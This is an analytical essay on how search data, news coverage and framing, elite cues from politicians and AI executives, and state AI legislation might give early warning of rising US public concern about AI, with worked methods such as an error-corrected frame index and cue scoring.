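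The duration of a surge may be more informative than its height. An analyst can treat the average of the four weeks before an event as normal and count the days until half of the rise has gone. If the worried-query ratio jumps from 1% to 3%, she counts the days until it falls to 2%, then checks it again after two months. Google supplies daily figures for only about nine months at a time, so she needs separate downloads for the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and the stock market scare over the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. She should not change her forecast if the surge disappears within two weeks. Raising it modestly would be justified if the ratio stays at twice its old level for two months and Wikipedia views show a similar sustained rise.

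Search data would be most useful just after a sudden shock. If an AI system caused a deadly accident the day after Gallup finished its interviews, the next reading could be a month away, but searches would jump within hours. Mellon's results for terrorism suggest that this jump could give an early indication of how much Gallup's figure would rise.

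## What news coverage can show

People often search for AI because they have seen it in the news, so an analyst might notice a shift in concern earlier by following the news itself. She can measure the *volume* of coverage, which is the number of stories about AI, and the *frame* of each story, which is the aspect of AI it emphasizes, such as jobs, child safety or loss of control. She can also track *media storms*, which are sudden and sustained bursts of coverage across many outlets. These measures can change independently. A product launch may double the volume while the frames stay positive, and reporters may shift their focus from AI's uses to its victims without writing more stories.

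Even the volume of coverage is hard to measure, because most articles that mention AI are about something else. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) searched 12 news organisations and found 48,201 articles, but only 8,924 had AI as a central topic, and some of the others were about Air India. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 318 Swedish opinion pieces that mentioned AI and judged that 74 were really about it. If business reporters start mentioning AI in every story on company profits, a keyword count will rise even if the number of articles about AI itself does not.

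### Media storms

Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave (2014), in *Two faces of media attention*, defined a media storm as coverage of an item that rises suddenly, reaches a very high level and stays there for at least a week. They added that a true storm should appear in several outlets. They found that storms in the United States and Belgium behaved alike, even though the two countries' media are very different.

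*Catching Fire in the News*, a 2026 book by Boydstun and three colleagues, sets numerical thresholds for these criteria (UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* introduces the book). Coverage has to grow by at least 150% from one week to the next, and five large American newspapers have to publish at least 100 articles between them in the first week. If coverage of an AI accident rose from 20 articles to 120, it would qualify as long as it lasted. But if the same papers already ran 300 articles a week on AI in general, that total would have to reach 750. Analysts should therefore look for storms about particular events, such as an accident or a lawsuit, rather than about AI as a whole.

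The seriousness of a problem doesn't determine whether news coverage of it surges. The New York Times published 860 articles on police use of deadly force in June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, compared with just over 100 a year in the decade before 2014. Police killed more than 1,000 people a year throughout this period.

The book attributes storms to three ingredients, which it calls heat, fuel and oxygen. Heat is how newsworthy the event is, fuel is how well it connects to things people already care about, and oxygen is free space in the news plus attention from politicians, celebrities and social media. All three were strong in every storm the researchers examined, and at least one was weak in each of the 43 similar events that did not become storms. For example, the loss of the Titan submersible in 2023, which killed five people, set off a storm, but the sinking of a migrant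 boat off Greece a few days earlier did not, though it killed hundreds.

This perfect record is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose and rated the ingredients knowing which events had become storms. They also rated oxygen partly by how much attention an event received outside the news, which nobody can know on the first day. They conclude that storms are largely unpredictable. An analyst can still detect one within about a week. *Reap the Wild Wind* (2024) offers a method without fixed thresholds, in which software flags unusual periods of coverage and experts decide which are storms.

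### Whether news leads the public

A storm would be useful as a leading indicator only if the public's priorities changed after the coverage did. Stone and McCombs made an early attempt to measure this delay in *Tracing the Time Lag in Agenda-Setting* (1981). They counted the column inches Time and Newsweek gave to each issue, month by month, and compared them with the issues that 302 students at Syracuse University named as most important in October 1973.

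The students' answers correlated strongly with the magazines of two and three months earlier (0.72 and 0.77), but weakly with the previous month's (0.24) and hardly at all with those of three months later (0.05). This is what we would expect if news led opinion. But voters interviewed in Charlotte, North Carolina, in October 1972 gave nearly the opposite result. Their answers correlated at 0.01 with the magazines of two months earlier and at 0.91 with those of three months later. Stone and McCombs attribute this to the presidential election, which the magazines covered heavily but few voters named as an issue. When they left it out, the correlations rose to at least 0.77.

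They tentatively estimated a delay of two to six months. The estimate is weaker still because each correlation compares only about half a dozen issues. With so few issues, two unrelated lists would have a correlation of at least 0.77, positive or negative, about one time in ten. The delay also depends on the issue. Two weeks after the Middle East war began, the students already ranked it second. Salwen, in a thesis on environmental coverage, found that it affected salience most after eight to ten weeks.

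Later studies support the general idea that coverage affects salience, but not any fixed delay. Geiß used surveys from the German elections of 2009, 2013 and 2017, and all 20 of his tests supported the idea, though the estimated size of the effect varied a lot with the method and the effect was weaker at the later elections. Day-by-day data are much less consistent. In *The Media's Conditional Agenda-Setting Power*, only a quarter of the results fitted the theory at the usual level of statistical significance. The results depended partly on how salient the issue already was and how sharply coverage spiked, so a delay measured for the economy may not apply to an issue that almost nobody names.

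Bruinsma and colleagues cite Swedish evidence for the same conclusion. Issues that traditional news covered heavily came to seem more important to the public over time, but issues that got little coverage showed no such effect. A modest increase in stories about AI may therefore not change how important the public thinks AI is.

The 2023 false alarm also fits badly with a delay of two to six months, because Gallup's technology figure was still at 1% or less that December. A proper test for AI would need a long series of regular polls, which are rare.

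### The 2017 experiment

In all of these studies, editors may have been following their readers' interests. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, avoided this problem by persuading news outlets to publish at randomly chosen times.

The researchers recruited 48 outlets, most of them small, and used 33 in the main experiments. For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write about the same subject within one of 11 broad policy areas, such as immigration, jobs or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly chose one for publication, usually on the Tuesday. In the other week, the outlets worked as normal. The researchers ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016, counting Twitter posts about the whole policy area in both weeks.

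On the first day, the articles increased the number of posts by 19.4%. Over the week they produced 13,166 extra posts, a 10.4% increase on the whole week's posts. The researchers report a 62.7% increase because they compare the week's extra posts with the number on an average day. An increase of 10.4% is large for an average of about three extra articles, mostly in small outlets. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans, men and women, and across regions. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the view the articles took.

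The experiment is the best evidence that news causes public discussion, but it can't show that news causes lasting salience. The effect had faded to about zero by the sixth day. King and his colleagues counted posts rather than asking people to name the country's most important problem, and a person can post about water quality and still tell Gallup that her main concern is inflation. They also chose weeks they expected to be quiet, when a story has little competition. Each run tested a single burst of coverage, so the experiment can't rule out a lasting effect from months of repeated coverage.

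### How journalists cover AI

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites several studies that found a sharp rise in AI coverage. Research on how that coverage frames AI gives analysts two reasons to be careful.

American coverage of AI is gloomy, but so is American coverage of other subjects. Piper and Pearman had two language models rate the tone of articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East. They also rated 4,000 articles that their search returned but that were not mainly about AI.

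| Estimated share of articles with a negative tone | North America | Other three regions |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly about AI | 33% | 13% to 15% |
| Mainly about something else | 41% | 15% to 25% |

North American journalists were less negative about AI than about the other subjects in the sample. Their AI stories were also 15 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to convey a cautionary lesson, but the gap fell to 5 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone. The comparison articles all came from a search for "AI", so they may not represent the news in general. Even so, an analyst who sees a series of negative stories about AI should check whether the same newspapers have become more negative overall.

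Outlets can also use the same frame to make opposite complaints. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the harms in 12,385 articles from six countries into seven categories. The table shows what share of articles reported each kind of harm in American outlets at either end of the political spectrum.

| Harm | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
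|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The right-wing outlets appear more worried about discrimination, but many of their stories were about AI bias against conservatives. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. If both kinds of story became more common, the share of articles about discrimination would rise without Americans getting any closer to agreeing on a problem. The right-wing figures are also less certain because they are based on fewer than 500 articles.

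Coverage also differs between countries, so an analyst can't use one country's coverage to judge concern in another. Social, economic and environmental harm appeared in 25% of the Israeli articles, 37% of the American and 45% of the South African. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites an analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found almost no mention of risk.

The news articles Piper and Pearman studied end in September 2024, and those Allaham and his colleagues studied end in October 2024. Both sets miss the rise in worry about AI in 2025 and the data-centre disputes of 2026. Anyone who wants to follow the frames in current coverage has to collect the articles on their own.

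### What frames do to readers

An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 tested how much a single article can change opinions of AI. In May 2024, 829 Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, and 877 read a similar one on its risks. A control group of 1,330 read only a short definition of AI. All then rated AI's likely effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life from 1 to 7.

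The positive article raised the average rating by 0.40 points. The negative article lowered it by 0.80 points and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points. In an earlier experiment, Brewer, Wilson and their colleagues used single sentences and got much smaller effects. Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read that it could improve lives and 55% among those who read that it could end humanity.

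The larger effects may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers dropped people who spent less than 30 seconds on their article, but they couldn't screen the control group this way because it had no article, so the groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they read. Each article also combined several frames, so the results can't show whether jobs or safety mattered more. The bigger limitation for a forecaster is that the experiment measured worry only right after reading. The researchers didn't ask participants to rank AI against the cost of living or check a month later whether the effect had lasted.

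### Building a frame index

Harm that people feel has done more than distant danger to make other issues salient, so the most useful *frame index* is probably the share of AI articles that present AI as harming ordinary people now. As with worried searches, the analyst should also track the total number of these articles, which is the share multiplied by the number of AI articles.

She begins with a fixed list of outlets that includes national and local news, broadcasters, and papers on the left and right. Paywalls can distort the list. Allaham and his colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles they identified, partly because many outlets charge for access. She then draws a random sample of, say, 400 AI articles a month. She can screen out passing mentions with the method that worked best for Piper and Pearman. A language model names each article's three central topics, and she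 keeps the article if AI is one of them.

Next she writes a *codebook*, a set of rules for deciding whether an article uses the frame, with examples of difficult cases. She could borrow a good rule from Bruinsma and colleagues, who counted a risk only if it was part of an article's main argument. Under that rule, a story about a worker replaced by software would count, but a story about a chip company's profits that mentions layoffs in its last paragraph wouldn't.

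A language model can then apply the codebook to every article, but changing the model can change the results. The two models that Piper and Pearman used agreed only moderately on which moral keywords mattered most. The analyst should keep the model and instructions fixed, and recode a year of old articles whenever she has to replace the model. Models can also base their coding on a politician's name instead of what the article says about him. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) cites work that reduced this bias by replacing politicians' names with invented ones.

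Two people should also code some of the articles without seeing the model's answers. Allaham and his colleagues checked their model on 300 harms they had classified by hand. It scored 0.90 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses real cases or flags false ones. F1 alone is not enough to correct the index, because missed cases lower the estimated share and false ones raise it, and F1 combines both errors into one number.

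The analyst needs the *hit rate*, the share of articles with the frame that the model correctly flags, and the *false-positive rate*, the share of articles without it that the model flags anyway. The share the model reports is made up of both:

*reported share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate*

Solving for the true share gives

*true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (hit rate − false-positive rate)*

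Suppose that people find the frame in 60 of 300 articles. The model flags 48 of those 60, a hit rate of 80%, and 24 of the other 240, a false-positive rate of 10%. It then flags 17% of articles in March and 24% in June. The corrected shares are (0.17 − 0.10)/0.70 = 10% and (0.24 − 0.10)/0.70 = 20%, where 0.70 is the hit rate minus the false-positive rate. The frame's share of articles therefore doubled, although the uncorrected share rose by only about two-fifths.

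The error rates are estimates too. With only 240 articles to go on, the true false-positive rate could easily be 14%.

| | Reported by the model | Corrected, 10% false positives | Corrected, 14% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 17% | 10% | 4.5% |
| June | 24% | 20% | 15.2% |
| Rise | 7 points | 10 points | 10.6 points |

The corrected level depends heavily on the error rate, but the rise hardly does, so the analyst should trust the change more than the level. The correction enlarges the rise and its sampling error in the same proportion, so it doesn't make the rise any more certain. With 400 articles a month, the rise is about 2.5 standard errors with or without the correction. This assumes that the model's error rates are the same in June as in March. If journalists start writing about a new kind of harm that the codebook doesn't cover, the error rates will change, so she should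 have people check another hundred or so articles every few months.

### Possible early signs

Some changes in coverage might come before a rise in salience. Stories about AI could move from the technology pages to politics and local news, where people who don't follow technology would see them. Reporters could also begin to name victims and culprits, such as a particular child harmed by a particular company's chatbot. Both changes would make AI seem closer to readers' lives, and might make readers more likely to think of AI when Gallup polls them.

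No study appears to have tested whether either change comes before a rise in the share of people who name AI as a top problem. The available evidence suggests that neither is enough by itself. Bruinsma and colleagues describe research by Dennis Nguyen on coverage from the decade before ChatGPT, in which AI stories increasingly dealt with international politics, security and finance. Nguyen saw this as a sign that AI was becoming political, but by September 2026 the shift in mass concern still hadn't happened. News stories have also named victims for years. The articles that Allaham and his colleagues collected include the case of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her because facial recognition software had matched her to a carjacking suspect.

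A move to the politics pages could also affect the frame index directly. In the North American articles Piper and Pearman studied, politics had the most negative coverage of the 15 industries they compared. Coverage would therefore probably become more negative as political reporters took it up, even if no reporter changed how she wrote about AI. The analyst should calculate the index separately for each news section to distinguish this effect from a change in how reporters frame AI.

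A forecaster could test both signs on older issues. She would list the issues that almost nobody named in a given year, including the many that never became top concerns, and record where a sample of articles on each appeared and whether they named a victim or culprit. If the issues that later became top concerns showed these changes no more often than the rest, she could drop both signs. Until someone runs this test, either sign is a reason to look more closely at the next few polls, but is too weak to change a forecast by much.

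## What leaders' and parties' statements can show

Many news stories about AI report what leaders have said about it. An *elite cue* is a public statement by a politician, party, expert or executive that people use to form their own position. If enough people form their views on AI this way, an analyst who followed a few dozen prominent speakers might detect a coming change in concern before it appeared in polls. But this works only if the speakers change their positions before the public does, and politicians often follow their voters instead.

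### Zaller's account of how people take positions

In his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, the political scientist John Zaller argued that most people know little about most issues and take their positions from leaders they trust. A message changes someone's mind only if she receives it, meaning that she notices and understands it, and then accepts it:

*share persuaded = share who receive the message × share of those who accept it*

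People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they also know which side a message comes from, so they reject more of those from the other side. The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that half of people accept a warning about AI from leaders they trust.

| Attention to politics | Receive the warning | Persuaded, if leaders they trust give it | Persuaded, if only the other party gives it |
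|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Medium | 50% | 25% | 12% |
| High | 90% | 45% | 4.5% |

If leaders of both parties give the warning, everyone moves the same way, and people attentive to politics move furthest. If only Democrats give it, attentive Democrats move about 40 points further than attentive Republicans, but the gap is two points among people who ignore politics. Zaller found this pattern in American opinion on the Vietnam War. While leaders agreed about the war, attentive people supported it most, whatever their politics. After the leaders split, attentive liberals turned against it and attentive conservatives did not.

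Climate change produced a similar split. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that how much political news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about global warming. It had no influence on their doubts about evolution, presumably because politicians argue about evolution much less. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) argues that people rely on partisan cues especially when the science is far beyond them, as it also is with AI.

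### What moved American concern about climate change

The best comparable evidence is about climate change. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of American concern from 2002 to 2010 and tested what rose and fell with it. Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013) lists the study's measures.

| Factor | Measures | Effect on concern |
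|---|---|---|
| Elite cues | Congressional press statements by party, roll-call votes, hearings | Among the largest |
| Economy and war | Unemployment, GDP, oil price, war deaths | Economy among the largest; recession and war both lowered concern |
| News | Stories on network television, in the New York Times and in three newsmagazines | Important, but itself largely a product of elite cues and the economy |
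| Advocacy | Stories in environmental and conservative magazines, mentions of Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* | Small, except for the film |
| Scientific information | Articles in *Science* and popular magazines, major assessments | Minimal |
| Weather | Heat, heavy rain, drought, an overall index of extremes | None |

According to The Journalist's Resource's *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, the two strongest single effects on concern about climate change were Democratic statements in Congress, which raised it, and Republican votes, which lowered it. The timing described in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle and Jenkins, 2012) fits this finding. Concern grew in 2006 and early 2007, after Gore's film, and declined once Republicans began to question the problem. It rose briefly in 2009 while Democrats pushed for legislation, then fell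 sharply when Republicans fought the bill in the Senate.

The model explained nearly 80% of the variation in concern, but with only nine years of data, or 36 quarters, nine random measures would explain about a quarter of it by chance. When two of the three researchers extended the data to the end of 2013 and used a different method, cues and the economy still mattered, but so did weather. They warned that even 52 quarters were too few to establish what caused what, and that their full model probably fitted the data too closely.

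In a note, Brulle and colleagues describe a check that gives a forecaster more reason to worry. When they added the previous quarter's concern to the model, none of the other measures remained statistically significant. They left the previous quarter's concern out, citing methodologists who argue that including it can hide real effects. That may be the right choice for explaining why concern changed. But a forecaster always knows the previous reading, and this check provides no evidence that counting statements in Congress would improve a forecast based on it.

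The index also measures worry rather than salience, so even if cues about AI work as cues about climate did, they might not lead more people to name AI in Gallup's polls.

Leaders' statements can also push people away from the position they support. Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, used nearly 200 polls to measure climate scepticism back to 1986 and concluded that statements by Democratic leaders caused a backlash that increased it. Brulle and his colleagues found that Democratic statements raised concern. These results can both be right if such statements raise concern among Democrats by more than they lower it among Republicans, since the national average would then rise while the parties moved apart.

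### Whether leaders lead or follow

Merkley and Stecula found that Democratic cues "lead, rather than follow, public opinion" on climate change (quoted in ZME Science, 2020). But researchers who compared legislators' Twitter messages with the public's during the 113th Congress, in 2013 and 2014, found that legislators were more likely to follow public discussion of an issue than to lead it, even after accounting for news coverage. Legislators also responded more to their own supporters than to the general public.

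Merkley and Stecula studied what people think about an issue, while the Twitter data show which issues people talk about. Leaders may therefore shape opinion on issues that the public has already taken up. This is discouraging for an analyst waiting for a rise in salience, because the Twitter data are closer to what she wants to predict.

Some politicians seem to have followed voters on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, writes that legislators "suddenly realize" shortly before the November midterms that they could gain politically by cracking down. Leubsdorf (2026), in *Trump's adamant AI stance*, writes that the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, reversed his position during a tight reelection race and urged regulators to stop issuing new permits for data centres. A statement like Abbott's may be a sign that voters' views have already shifted.

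Voters can also take their positions from politicians. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz studied this in a 2009 paper, using surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly. During the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush and Al Gore argued over investing Social Security money in the stock market, and opinion on the question became more closely tied to vote choice. Lenz found that many people had learned their candidate's position and adopted it, rather than choosing a candidate by the issue. The same could happen with AI. If Republicans grew less worried, for example, it might be because they already supported a president who dismissed the danger.

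A single cue probably does little to change opinion. Skytte (2025) found in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* that party cues in real news stories barely changed most people's views on policy. Cues that people hear every week for years might still have an effect, but one speech is unlikely to move a national poll.

### Cues about AI from 2023 to 2026

On May 30, 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and neither party clearly opposed it. Under Zaller's account, worry should then have risen across the public. Pew's figures for that year did rise in every age group, though the salience of AI stayed near zero. But ChatGPT and heavy news coverage arrived in the same months,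 so nobody can say how much of the rise in worry was due to the warnings.

The next large burst came in 2026. In July more than 1,200 workers at leading AI companies asked for Washington's help with a plan for slowing AI down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of AI models. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours. But some industry leaders bristled at the idea that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

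This time a party leader, President Trump, responded. He had already dismissed fears of extinction on September 10, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). On September 13 he blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he called the criticism a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to WPLG's *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). But he also conceded that some guardrails were possible, and on September 29 he signed a voluntary accord with AI companies.

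Other politicians' positions were clearer. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that Barack Obama urged Democrats to campaign on AI, with plans to address safety, children and lost jobs. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but saw no need for "everybody to panic".

*Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, began the day after the "SICK conspiracy" remark. It shows that Republicans were far from following their president.

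| | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's work as president | 37% | 4% | 77% | 32% |
| Approve of his handling of AI | 19% | 4% | 40% | 15% |
| Not sure about his handling of AI | 29% | 10% | 42% | 36% |
| Put safety ahead of innovation in AI | 76% | 80% | 73% | 77% |

Only about half as many Republicans approved of Trump on AI as approved of him overall, and 42% had no view. The undecided Republicans are the ones to watch because, if Lenz is right, many of them will adopt Trump's position once they learn it, and the share who put safety first will fall from 73%. If that share stays at 73% while Trump moves towards regulation, voters are more likely to be leading him.

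Two more cues came from outside the parties in November. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Amodei had signed the Center's 2023 statement, so two sources of warnings about AI were now in conflict. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

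### Warnings from people who build AI

A warning from an AI executive might persuade more people than one from a politician, because executives know the technology and seem to be speaking against their own interest. They also don't represent a party, so the attentive partisans Zaller describes have less reason to reject what they say. The study by Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins can't test this, because its measures of elite cues all come from Congress and don't include industry statements, such as an oil executive asking for less drilling.

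The advantage disappears if people come to think the warning is self-serving, and critics began to argue this within hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they only wanted to shape regulation in their favour, or that the warning was "an election-season psyop". Experts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) also thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies called the concerns overblown or self-serving.

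Amodei's delay should be harder to dismiss than his essay, because delaying a model costs money. But a critic can say that a six-week delay costs little, and a delay in training is less visible to the public than withdrawing a model from sale.

No published experiment seems to have compared the same AI warning from an executive and from a politician. A pollster could run one by showing everyone an identical paragraph about the dangers of AI and randomly attributing it to an AI executive, a Democratic senator, a Republican senator or nobody. She would ask about worry immediately, then ask the "most important problem" question a few weeks later without mentioning AI first. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1% and 3% naming AI, she would need about 770 people in each group, or roughly 3,100 in all, before allowing for weighting and dropout.

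Until someone does this, an analyst should record executives' warnings separately from politicians' and give the executives' warnings no extra weight. The 2023 statement drew more agreement than the 2026 warnings, and no shift in mass concern followed.

### How to code elite cues

To turn statements into a series, the analyst records who spoke, the speaker's party, whether the statement raises alarm (+1), lowers it (−1) or is mixed (0), and how many people it reached. She can estimate the audience by counting how many of ten outlets on a fixed list report the statement within two days. The audience figures below are invented, but the statements are real.

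| Date (2026) | Speaker | Party | Direction | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week before September 13 | Barack Obama | Democratic | +1 | 5 |
| September 12 | Dario Amodei | None | +1 | 9 |
| September 12 | David Sacks | Republican | −1 | 3 |
| September 13 | Donald Trump | Republican | −1 | 10 |
| September 13 | Mike Johnson | Republican | 0 | 4 |

For each party, she then calculates

*net direction = sum of (direction × audience) / sum of audience*

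The Republicans' score is (−3 − 10 + 0)/17 = −0.76 and the Democrats' is +1, so the parties are 1.76 apart out of a possible 2. She should also track the total audience, since two parties can disagree completely without many people hearing about it.

The size of the audience matters more than the number of statements. Brulle credited the effect of Gore's film to news coverage rather than to cinema attendance. Merkley and Stecula likewise measured cues in news coverage, using automated coding. Counting statements where they are made is easier to do consistently over decades. *Time to Wake Up* (2021) used every floor speech on climate in the Congressional Record from 1996 to 2015 to track how often each party raised the subject. But few voters hear floor speeches, and the speeches responded to news stories and outside events.

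How the analyst codes hard cases can change the result. If she counts Abbott's call to stop permits for data centres as a Republican warning, with an audience of 4, the Republican score rises from −0.76 to −0.43. He might have been thinking of water and electricity rather than AI, so she should record the subject of each cue and calculate separate scores for data centres, jobs and loss of control. Musk is also hard to classify. He holds no office, but he worked in Trump's administration in 2025, and many Republicans may treat him as one of their own. The analyst should write rules for such cases before she begins and have a second person code a sample independently.

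### What a widening party gap would mean

By September 2026, Americans had not settled on which party they preferred on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*), but a week later Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage. In the AP-NORC poll of September 24–28, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) still described AI as one of the few areas with bipartisan support.

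The size of the party gap depends heavily on the question. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. In *Trump and AI*, the gap was 7 points on putting safety first but 36 points on approval of Trump's handling of AI. Questions that name a politician partly measure what people think of him, so the analyst should follow a question that doesn't. The change in the gap must also be large to be distinguishable from sampling error. If about 800 supporters of each party answered the AP-NORC poll, the 22-point gap has a standard error of about 3 points and would have to widen by about 9 points by the next such poll.

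A widening partisan gap can signal rising salience, because journalists cover conflict and people often name whatever politicians are arguing about. The gap also limits how far concern can spread. If Democrats, Republicans and independents each make up a third of the public, and 12% of Democrats, 6% of independents and 1% of Republicans name AI, the national figure is about 6%, compared with 12% if everyone named it at the Democrats' rate. The limit may not matter for the shift defined here, because the national figure would reach 3% if 9% of Democrats named AI and no one else did.

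Climate change shows both effects. The Survey Center on American Life's *Toward a Climate Change Consensus?* reports that by September 2019 Democrats ranked it among their top voting issues, while it remained a much lower priority for Republicans. The parties didn't have to divide this way. According to AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, the partisan gap on the environment narrowed during the 1980s, Republicans turned against environmentalism only after 1990, and Britain's Conservatives never did. American leaders could still divide over AI in either direction, or not at all.

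The analyst should look at each party's figure as well as the gap between them. If the share of Democrats who say AI is moving too fast rose from 76% to 86% while the share of Republicans stayed at 54%, the gap would be 32 points. The gap would be the same if Democrats stayed at 76% and Republicans fell to 44%. Only the first case would be a reason to think a shift more likely, because worry would be spreading.

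## What bills, local disputes and campaigns can show

Filing a bill, blocking a building project or buying advertisements takes more effort or money than giving a speech, and leaves a dated record that analysts can count. Like speeches, these actions give early warning only if politicians act before public concern shifts.

### Whether lawmakers lead or follow

*Who Leads?*, a study by the political scientist Pablo Barberá and six colleagues, found that legislators follow public discussion more than they lead it. The researchers collected the 651,116 original posts that members of Congress sent on Twitter in 2013 and 2014, along with posts from about 25,000 randomly chosen American users, 10,000 followers of large news outlets and 10,000 supporters of each party. They used software to sort the posts into topics and kept 46 political issues, such as gun violence and student debt. They then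 tested how well each group's attention to an issue over the previous seven days predicted the other groups' attention.

The table shows what their model predicts when one group gives an issue 10 percentage points more of its attention for a single day.

| Who moves first | Who responds | Extra attention, added up over 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic supporters | Democrats in Congress | about 3 points |
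| Republican supporters | Republicans in Congress | about 3 points |
| General public | Democrats in Congress | 2 points |
| General public | Republicans in Congress | 1.5 points |
| Republicans in Congress | Republican supporters | 1.25 points |
| Democrats in Congress | Republican supporters | 0.75 points |

Attention in Congress was a very poor predictor of attention among the general public, the group Gallup polls. If members of Congress suddenly began posting about AI, an analyst could infer that committed partisans had probably taken up the issue, but not that the general public would soon do the same.

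The table understates politicians' influence in one respect, because politicians give political issues far more attention than the public does and so make 10-point changes more often. The model also averages over all 46 issues, and it can't rule out that an outside event moved both groups, one slightly before the other.

Committee hearings seem to follow events more than opinion. In *Problem detection in legislative oversight*, Bevan, Jennings and Pickup compared the number of congressional hearings in each quarter from 1956 to 2011 with measures of how bad a problem was, such as fuel prices, and with answers to Gallup's "most important problem" question. They used data from the Comparative Agendas Project, which sorts government activity in many countries into one list of topics. Hearings increased as conditions worsened on all four issues tested. Of the three issues with Gallup figures,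 hearings increased with public concern on two, the economy and energy. In Britain, committee reports followed conditions on three of six issues and did not increase with public concern on any.

Bevan and colleagues conclude that committees can work as an early warning system for policymakers. They didn't test whether hearings predict what people later tell Gallup, so their study doesn't show that hearings give early warning of public concern. If AI began to put many people out of work, hearings and public concern might both follow the employment figures, and an analyst would do better to watch those figures directly.

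### Why counts of bills mislead

State legislators have filed more AI bills every year since 2023. The figures below for 2023 to 2025 come from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* and *2025 State of State AI Policy*). The 2026 introductions come from Engine, a startup advocacy group (*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, 2026), and the 2026 enactments come from Babwah Brennen (*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 2026).

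| Year | AI bills introduced in the states | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | under 200 | – |
| 2024 | 634 | 99 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 |
| 2026 | more than 1,500 | 109 by July 1 |

Bill introductions rose more than sevenfold in three years. Gallup's technology figure was 1% or less in both December 2023 and September 2026, so an analyst who treated each year's record number of bills as a warning would have raised several false alarms.

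Congress has produced AI bills but no broad AI law. The Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images made with AI, so Mousicos (2026) slightly overstated the case in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* by writing at the end of October that no federal AI laws had passed.

The totals also depend on what the tracker includes. For 2025, Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only 210 bills, because it looked for those that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 589 private-sector bills that year, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). An analyst who switched trackers between years could mistake the difference between them for a sharp rise or fall in the number of bills.

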